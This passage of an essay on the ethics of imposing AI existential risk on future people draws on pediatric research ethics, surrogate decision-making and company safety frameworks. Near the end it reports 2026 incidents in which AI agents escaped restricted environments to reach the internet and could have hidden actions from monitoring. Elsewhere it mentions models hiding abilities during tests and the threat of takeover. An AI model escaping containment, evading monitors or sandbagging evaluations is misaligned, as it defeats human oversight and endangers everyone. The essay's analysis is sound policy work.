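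One way to fill the gap is to imagine people choosing without knowing which generation they belong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* discusses this proposal for medical research, adapted from John Rawls's idea of choosing the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance". People who might turn out to be past, present or future patients would accept some research risks, because they could expect to gain overall. But if they thought only of their own interests, they might also let researchers infect a few people with HIV to find a cure for millions. Almost all research ethicists would condemn that study. We could rule it out by requiring people behind the veil to respect moral limits, but then we would already need to know those limits. So even if people behind the veil would accept a 10% risk from AI in return for a longer future, that is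 weak evidence that anyone may impose that risk.

The best interests standard is more useful. In the first AI example, AI raised the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 85.5%, and a parent could reasonably agree to an operation that raised her child's chance of survival by the same amount. But the standard is much less clear about large gambles. Suppose a healthy girl will live to 80, and a pill has a 50% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 1,000. On average, the pill would add more than 400 years to her life. Her father might take such a pill himself, but it's hard to imagine a court letting him give it to her.

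Bostrom finds very high risks acceptable for people choosing for themselves. If surrogates should be more cautious with other people's lives than with their own, those risks would be too high to accept on behalf of future people, even if future people stood to gain as much as people choosing for themselves.

### Rules for research on children

Researchers who study children face a similar problem, because children can't consent and the research is partly for other people's benefit. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, describes how the rules have developed. Germany's 1931 guidelines, perhaps the first systematic ones, prohibited research on children if it "in any way endangers the child". Later guidelines are less strict, because doctors sometimes have to expose children to small risks to find out which doses of a medicine are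 safe. A parent usually has to give permission, and an ethics committee has to approve the study.

The committee asks whether each procedure might help the child who undergoes it. An experimental malaria drug might help, and it poses no "net risk" if its balance of risks and benefits is at least as good as that of the alternatives, including no treatment. But taking extra blood only for laboratory tests doesn't benefit the child, so all of its risk is net risk and has to be very low.

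These rules would be hard for AI's builders to meet. The benefit has to go to the person who bears the risk, so they couldn't justify endangering someone born in 2300 by pointing to a cure for ageing that saves people in 2035. They could point to protection from pandemics if it would still be working in that person's lifetime. They would also have to compare launching advanced AI now with doing nothing, treaties, respirators, narrow AI and launching the same system ten years later.

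Wendler thinks committees should consider the treatments that children would actually get. A drug that is worse than the best in the world may still be a good option for a child who would otherwise get nothing. If governments refused to buy respirators or sign treaties, AI builders could similarly argue that AI should be compared with the protection future people would actually get. A government that builds AI could not make this argument if it was the one refusing to take those measures.

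Many countries limit the net risks of research to the level people face in daily life. Bostrom's figure for healthy 20-year-olds implies a risk of death of about two in a million per day. A 1% risk from AI equals about 14 years of that risk, all at once. An advocate might reply that future people will live with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so danger will be ordinary for them. Wendler describes the same problem with children in war zones, whom researchers could expose to enormous risks if they took "daily life" literally. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this problem by referring to daily life in "a stable society".

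The fact that nobody can ask future people for consent also does little to justify building advanced AI. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2011) say in *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* that researchers may sometimes go ahead without consent when they can't practicably get it, but only if the risk is minimal.

An advocate could fairly object that the strictest limits apply only when a child gets nothing in return. A child with leukaemia may join a trial of a potentially fatal drug if it also offers her the best chance of survival. If AI would do the same for future people, the rules might permit a substantial risk. But Wendler notes that doctors consider any net risk inappropriate in ordinary treatment. So if launching AI is like treating a patient, its builders can't ask posterity to accept even the small net risks that research allows.

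### Protective work and commercial work

Many trials combine a promising treatment with procedures that don't help the patient, and research ethicists disagree about how to judge the combination. Under component analysis, a committee judges each procedure separately. Weijer and colleagues explain that a treatment is acceptable if experts honestly disagree about whether it is better than the usual care. The risks of a non-treatment procedure, such as an extra blood test, must be as small as good science allows and reasonable given the knowledge gained. For children, these risks can be at most slightly above minimal. The treatment's benefits can't offset these risks. Otherwise, a researcher could add a risky biopsy to a trial of an excellent drug and say that the children still gained overall.

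Wendler and Miller, in *Assessing research risks systematically*, object that the distinction between treatment and other procedures is unclear, and propose the net risks test instead. Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012), in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*, describe its steps. The committee reduces every risk as far as it can, and then asks whether each procedure's possible benefit to the patient makes up for the risk that remains. If not, the net risk must be low and the procedure valuable enough to society. Finally, the committee adds up the net risks and checks that the total isn't excessive.

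*Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) replies that the test fails to protect patients and doesn't explain how doctors can be justified in offering them a place in a trial. The second criticism matters less for AI, because AI developers are not in a doctor's position toward future people.

To see what each method would mean for AI, suppose a company builds a protective system that adds 2 percentage points of existential risk and removes 5 points of background risk. The company also sells AI agents to businesses, which adds another point and removes none. Governments could instead use narrow AI and better public health to remove 4 points of background risk while adding almost no risk. For simplicity, assume the risks can be added together.

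| Method | Protective system | Commercial agents | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | Not judged separately | Not judged separately | Acceptable, because total risk falls by 2 points |
| Component analysis | Acceptable only if experts honestly disagree about whether it beats the alternative | Unacceptable, because 1 point is far above minimal risk | Unacceptable |
| Net risks test | Net risk of 1 point, because the alternative is better | Net risk of 1 point | Unacceptable unless 2 points counts as low |

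Despite its name, the net risks test doesn't allow the company to offset the risk of its products against the benefit of its protective system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on clinical research gives a good reason. A researcher who wants blood for the laboratory could give the patient the new treatment without drawing any blood, so he needs a separate justification for drawing it. Likewise, if the company could build its protective system without selling agents, it needs a separate justification for selling them.

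The company might say that it can't, because sales pay for the protective work. Bernabe and colleagues report that in Rid and Wendler's later version of the test, the committee handles this kind of case by asking whether the benefits of other procedures in the same study justify a procedure's net risk. That seems reasonable if the company has no other source of money. But governments could pay for the protective system through taxes, as they pay for vaccines, and the company would have to show why that wouldn't work.

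It may also be impossible to separate protective work from commercial work, because the same model could detect outbreaks and write advertisements. Most of the danger might come from launching the model at all. But committees could still judge each of the company's decisions separately. If it launches six months early to beat a competitor, posterity may gain nothing from the earlier launch, in which case the system's protective value wouldn't justify the extra risk. Commercial work can also make protection less effective, as when a race to sell AI makes rival governments less willing to sign a treaty. Research ethicists would call this an indirect net risk, like that of a cancer drug that stops a patient's other medicines from working.

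### A surrogate with something to gain

Parents can't enrol a child in a risky trial unless an ethics committee also approves it. Bernabe and colleagues think the company that makes a drug should supply the analysis of its risks, since it knows most about the drug, while the committee makes its own evaluation and the final decision. An AI company that estimates the danger of its own system and then decides whether that danger is acceptable is doing both jobs. No comparable committee has the power to refuse a launch on behalf of future people.

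The decision-makers also have a lot to gain. Bostrom notes that people who join a successful launch "might gain disproportionate profits and glory". Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition motivate Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, more than money does. But almost everyone alive today has a conflict of interest, because successful AI might cure their diseases and greatly extend their lives. Suppose a dying man could save himself only with a machine that would also treat his healthy baby. The machine might give the baby some protection from later illness, but it would have a 10% chance of killing them both. The man would be a very poor judge of whether that protection was worth the risk to the baby.

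The man would at least have a strong reason to make sure the machine was safe, because he would be inside it. AI builders have the same reason, whereas a surgeon survives if an operation goes wrong. But sharing a risk doesn't give people the same interest in taking it. In the earlier examples, people alive today who followed their own interests would launch AI when its risk fell to about 19%, but humanity would have the best chance of survival if they waited until it fell to about 1%.

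A surrogate for posterity also decides for many generations rather than one patient, and what is best for one generation may not be best for another. The best interests standard requires her to compare how a particular person would fare with and without AI, but she often can't, because the choice affects who is born.

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when they test a treatment on whole towns or hospitals at once. Weijer and colleagues write that it is unclear who may speak for such groups, and on what authority. They also point out that communities already make binding decisions for their members on matters such as taxes and speed limits. But future people, unlike residents who dislike a speed limit, can't vote out those who made the decision.

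### How well do surrogates know their patients?

Even surrogates who love the patient often misjudge what the patient wants. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies that compared patients' preferences with their surrogates' predictions. Agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time.

Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to argue that old people value staying alive. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health, and their surrogates underestimated this reluctance. The study also shows that surrogates can misjudge how even people they know would trade length of life against quality, and anyone deciding whether to launch AI has to judge that trade-off as part of the decision.

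*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors could reflect how much risk they would take themselves, even when they understood what their partner wanted. This is especially worrying for AI, because people could agree that future generations will want long, free lives and still disagree about whether to risk extinction to provide them.

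One study in the dementia review found that surrogates predicted patients' wishes better after hearing them discuss their values, but *I Wish I Knew* reports that earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not significantly improve surrogates' accuracy. We can't have such conversations with posterity. Surrogates can also learn from a bad choice if the patient recovers and tells them about it, but nobody will be left to learn if AI causes human extinction.

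### Somebody has to decide

Advocates of AI can reply that banning it would also be deciding on posterity's behalf, just as a mother who refuses an operation for her baby decides for the baby.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go badly. AI development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computers and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and dangerous when it ended. Enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. A temporary pause might even become permanent, because each new group of leaders could postpone the launch again if they were healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Future people could be much worse off in any of these cases, so a surrogate can't assume that delay is safe.

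This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only builders need to justify their choice. But the fact that somebody has to decide for a baby doesn't mean the surgeon may decide alone or on weaker evidence. Hospitals have rules about who decides as well as which treatments are acceptable.

Doctors can also postpone a non-urgent decision until an unconscious patient wakes up. Later generations will be able to decide about AI for themselves, if humanity survives that long. They will still be choosing for the people who come after them, but they will probably know more about how to make AI safe and will certainly know more about what their own generation wants.

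The present generation could instead claim the authority of an earlier self. Suppose a woman writes that she doesn't want doctors to prolong her life if she develops dementia, and later, with dementia, she seems to enjoy her days. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought her earlier wishes should prevail if she had lost the capacity to run her own life. His view is controversial even for dementia, and it is harder to apply to humanity because people in 2300 will presumably be at least as capable of making decisions as we are.

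### A guardian for future people

When parents have a conflict of interest, a court can appoint an independent guardian for their child. Governments could do something similar for posterity. In 2001, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations and appointed a former judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from government bodies and comment on bills that would affect future people. He had no veto, but he could ask for time to prepare his opinion, which gave him some power to delay a bill. Some members of parliament complained that he could interfere too much in their work. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't appoint a successor and later abolished the commission.

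A guardian who dealt with AI would find Shoham's powers useful, because she would need to see a company's safety tests and have enough time to study them before the launch. But politicians easily got rid of a guardian who only gave advice about bills. They would have much stronger reasons to get rid of one who was holding up a technology they expected to bring them wealth, military power and longer lives. One short-lived office doesn't show that every guardian would fail, but a guardian for posterity would probably need a fixed term and legal protection from the people she was supposed to restrain.

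A guardian also wouldn't know what future people want, and she might hope for a cure for ageing as much as anyone else. She would do better to ask questions that don't depend on their preferences, such as whether the protection would last long enough to reach them and whether anything safer would work as well. She would need the authority to approve a launch as well as to block one. Otherwise she would have little reason to consider the dangers of waiting, and might block a launch that would make future people safer. A national guardian would have no authority over a foreign company whose AI could endanger the same future people.

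## What would the AI risk have to satisfy in its own right?

If a lower total risk isn't enough, a guardian with the power to approve a launch would need to ask the builders to justify the new danger itself, just as a company that wants to open a chemical plant has to show that the plant is safe even if it also pays for a hospital. The lesser-evil defence already requires that no safer option would reduce the other risks adequately. Most people would also expect the builders to keep the danger small, take reasonable precautions and have some authority to impose the danger on everyone else.

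### Could something safer do the same job?

In the first AI example, building AI lowered total risk from 20% to 14.5%. Suppose governments instead used treaties, respirators and narrow AI, and these added no risk. They would match advanced AI by cutting background risk by 5.5 points. Advanced AI has to cut it by 15 points to get the same result, because it adds a risk of its own. Safer measures can therefore remove much less background risk than AI and still protect people better.

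Safer measures would also make AI harder to justify later. If they reduced background risk to 12%, and AI could then cut it to 4%, building AI would lower total risk only if it added less than about 8% risk of its own. Without those measures, the limit would be about 16%.

This is one argument for differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies first. Another is that some defences would also protect people from AI. DNA screening would make it harder for an AI system to order the parts of a virus, and better computer security would make it harder for one to escape. Also, if governments stockpile respirators and never need them, they will only have wasted some money.

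Advocates of AI can reply that nobody can prepare a specific defence against the unforeseen dangers that make up much of Ord's estimate. A respirator protects only against airborne dangers, but a superintelligence might recognise a new danger in time. This is probably their best argument that AI is necessary, though it concerns the dangers we know least about.

Holding back a technology can also leave people with something worse. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but made it more dependent on fossil fuels. His example is a good reason to ask what people will do without AI, but a weaker reason to build it now, because governments can still use safer defences while they wait.

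It may also be hard to keep AI narrow. Bostrom mentions the possibility of using AGI for specialised purposes without fully deploying it. For example, a laboratory could keep a powerful system isolated and release only its vaccine designs, after people had checked them. This would be an attractive compromise if developers could reliably keep the system isolated.

### How a pause could backfire

Delay gives up less than the other alternatives, because people could still get AI's protection later. By Ord's estimates, a year of waiting would also add very little risk from other dangers. But Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm.

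Some of them, such as secret military projects and a pause that never ends, would make delay more dangerous or more harmful than it looks. Others would weaken later efforts to make AI safe. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly written rules could keep companies busy with paperwork without reducing the real risks. If campaigners called for a pause that never happened and no catastrophe followed, people might ignore their next warning. AI companies might also unite to defend themselves and sideline safety researchers.

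A pause could make the world more dangerous in other ways. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict. A recession might lead people to see the world as a fight over limited resources.

Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these possibilities, and he accepts that calls for a pause could also do good, for example by attracting money for safety research. Many of his points are reasons to design a pause well. A treaty that covers computer hardware, allows inspections and sets a date for reconsidering the pause would avoid some of the dangers he lists. Hardly any of his points apply to DNA screening or respirators, which governments can pay for without pausing AI development.

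Builders who claim that AI is necessary therefore have to show that people need it soon and would still need it if governments took the cheaper measures first. For engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they haven't shown either.

### How much risk is too much?

Even a necessary risk can be too large. In February 2023 Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI that year, suggested the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

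By this definition, people take the risk to gain something rather than to prevent harm. Someone who doesn't much care what came before the Big Bang could reasonably object to facing a 2% risk of death so that Aaronson can learn the answer.

In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson wrote that even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at far more than 2%, because of dangers such as nuclear war and runaway climate change. He gave the race to build AI about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead, "with extreme caution".

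If those two chances are equal, AI prevents about as much harm as it causes. That isn't enough if a risk imposed on others has to prevent several times as much harm as it adds. At a ratio of five to one, a 2% risk would need at least a 10% chance of saving humanity. Aaronson has since become more worried. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote in a post of the same name that he was less confident of doom than they were, but fully convinced that governments needed to be more cautious.

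Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model. If a 2% risk to humanity's survival is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude and Gemini. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

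| Risk per release | Total after 10 releases | Total after 35 releases | Total after 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1% |

To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The risks probably aren't independent. If the main danger is that a particular training method makes models deceptive, then either many of the models are dangerous or few are, and the total risk could be well below 51%. But later models will be more capable, so each safe release is weaker evidence than we might hope that the next one will be safe.

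Aaronson was describing a single bargain, in which humanity takes the risk once and gets all the answers, so a limit of this kind makes sense only for AI development as a whole. Somebody would then have to divide it among the companies. If six companies shared a total limit of 2% equally, each could add only about a third of a percentage point of risk over its entire history. No company has accepted such a share, and nobody has the job of adding up the risks.

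The risk may already be far too high, even by the developers' own estimates. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Häggström doesn't say how much risk he would accept, but he thinks the current risk is a double-digit percentage and far above that limit. Others would dispute his estimate, but he replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, as drug makers must.

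### Have developers taken reasonable precautions?

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If an ability reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. An internal group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

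Häggström doubts that tests like these can show that a powerful model is safe. Testers can't try every situation the model will meet after its release. A model that recognises a test might hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already know it isn't deceiving them. Running the model to test it could also be dangerous. OpenAI's answer to hidden abilities is to find tests that reveal them, or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. That is sensible, but someone still has to know how high to set the estimate.

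Several incidents in 2026 showed how hard it is to keep AI agents contained. In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

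The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

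None of these incidents was an existential catastrophe, and it counts in OpenAI's favour that it stopped training, attacked its own defences and let outsiders examine them. But it took these steps after the incidents, so they don't show that it was careful beforehand.

In other dangerous industries, companies write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of their work. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because more capable models behave in complex new ways that are hard to analyse.

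An airline couldn't justify carrying passengers in a new kind of aircraft by saying that its safety was unusually hard to establish. It may be unreasonable to demand proof that a spelling checker won't end humanity, but nobody knows in advance which AI model will be the first truly dangerous one. Häggström therefore thinks developers should assume it is the one they are working on.

Physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test, in July 1945, without settling whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They had investigated this and thought it very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still described further work as "highly desirable". Häggström finds similar language in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, and released it despite also concluding that more research was needed.

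Precautions are also less reassuring if a developer can change them when they become expensive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features of companies' policies. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that reached a higher danger level would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company said this gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached that level. In February, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version of what it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Its criticism of the old rules seems fair, but it is also a good argument for letting someone outside the company decide when a model has become dangerous.

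### Whose permission would they need?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver stuck at a rising drawbridge who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but at least he asks, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody.

In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström thinks this kind of consent doesn't work for projects that affect a whole society. If everyone had a veto, any one of eight billion people could stop advanced AI, and the same rule would have stopped much of the progress that made people richer. But Häggström, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, thinks it would be misleading to say that people had given informed consent if they couldn't opt out.

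Häggström wants collective consent instead. This would require democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says neither condition is currently met.

Even this might not be enough. American voters can't consent for Brazilians. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström demanded a worldwide majority, but if 60% voted for a launch, 3.2 billion people would still face a danger they hadn't accepted. Few people think a majority may expose everyone else to a 10% chance of death, even if it may set their taxes. Children and people not yet born couldn't vote at all. Collective consent would make a launch easier to justify, especially if the risk were small, but it couldn't make up for failing the other conditions.

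Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, cars and the internet, and by what right anyone could now take AI away from the people who use it. These are good questions about chatbots, but they are a weaker objection to stopping superintelligence, because the inventors of the car weren't taking a known chance of killing everybody.

Häggström writes that polls suggest a "silent majority" in the West for slowing the race to superintelligence, citing press reports on Americans from 2023 and on Britons from 2025. Polls like these are better evidence that companies lack consent than of what people would agree to. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast might still accept a small risk in return for protection from pandemics. Polls of Americans and Britons also provide no evidence about opinion in India and China, where about a third of the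 world's people live.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

Companies often say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take the lead. GovAI reports that Anthropic gives this as a reason for its new policy, arguing that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.

Under its framework, OpenAI also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when it judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

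A rival changes the baseline only if the danger would remain after this company stopped. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a virus, a second model with the same ability may add little risk, because a terrorist needs only one. An AI takeover is different because each new system that could seize power is another chance for something to go wrong, however many others there are.

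Suppose a careful company could launch a superintelligence with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival might launch one with a 20% risk. If the careful company's system would prevent the rival's launch, launching first lowers the total risk if the rival is otherwise more than 50% likely to launch. But if the rival would launch anyway, and the first system did nothing to protect people from the second, the total risk would rise from 20% to 28%. A company relying on this argument therefore has to show that its rival would probably launch, and that its own system would stop the rival or protect people from the rival's system. Even then, on the attributional baseline, the company gets no credit for stopping the rival.

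OpenAI's rule is better in one respect, because it applies only after the company has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released such a system. Anthropic's argument depends on predicting what others would do, and acting on such predictions can help make them true. Häggström describes how DeepMind's founders hoped to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, and OpenAI's founders started their company partly because they distrusted DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company gave the others another rival to worry about. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a dangerous reactor fuel and imagine companies that would each "rather be a participant than a spectator" (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies).

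Häggström thinks the claim that someone else will build advanced AI explains what companies do but doesn't excuse it. He also doubts that Chinese leaders are any more eager than American ones to destroy the world.

Suppose ten companies each release a system with an independent 2% risk. Any nine of them create a total risk of 16.6%, and all ten create a risk of 18.3%, so each company can truthfully say that it adds only 1.7 percentage points. Similarly, if ten soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each can say that the prisoner would have died anyway, but nobody thinks this makes all ten innocent.

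The argument that rivals would build AI anyway is more convincing from a company that is trying to change what its rivals do. If it builds AI only because others would, it should be willing to stop when they stop, and to let inspectors check that it has.
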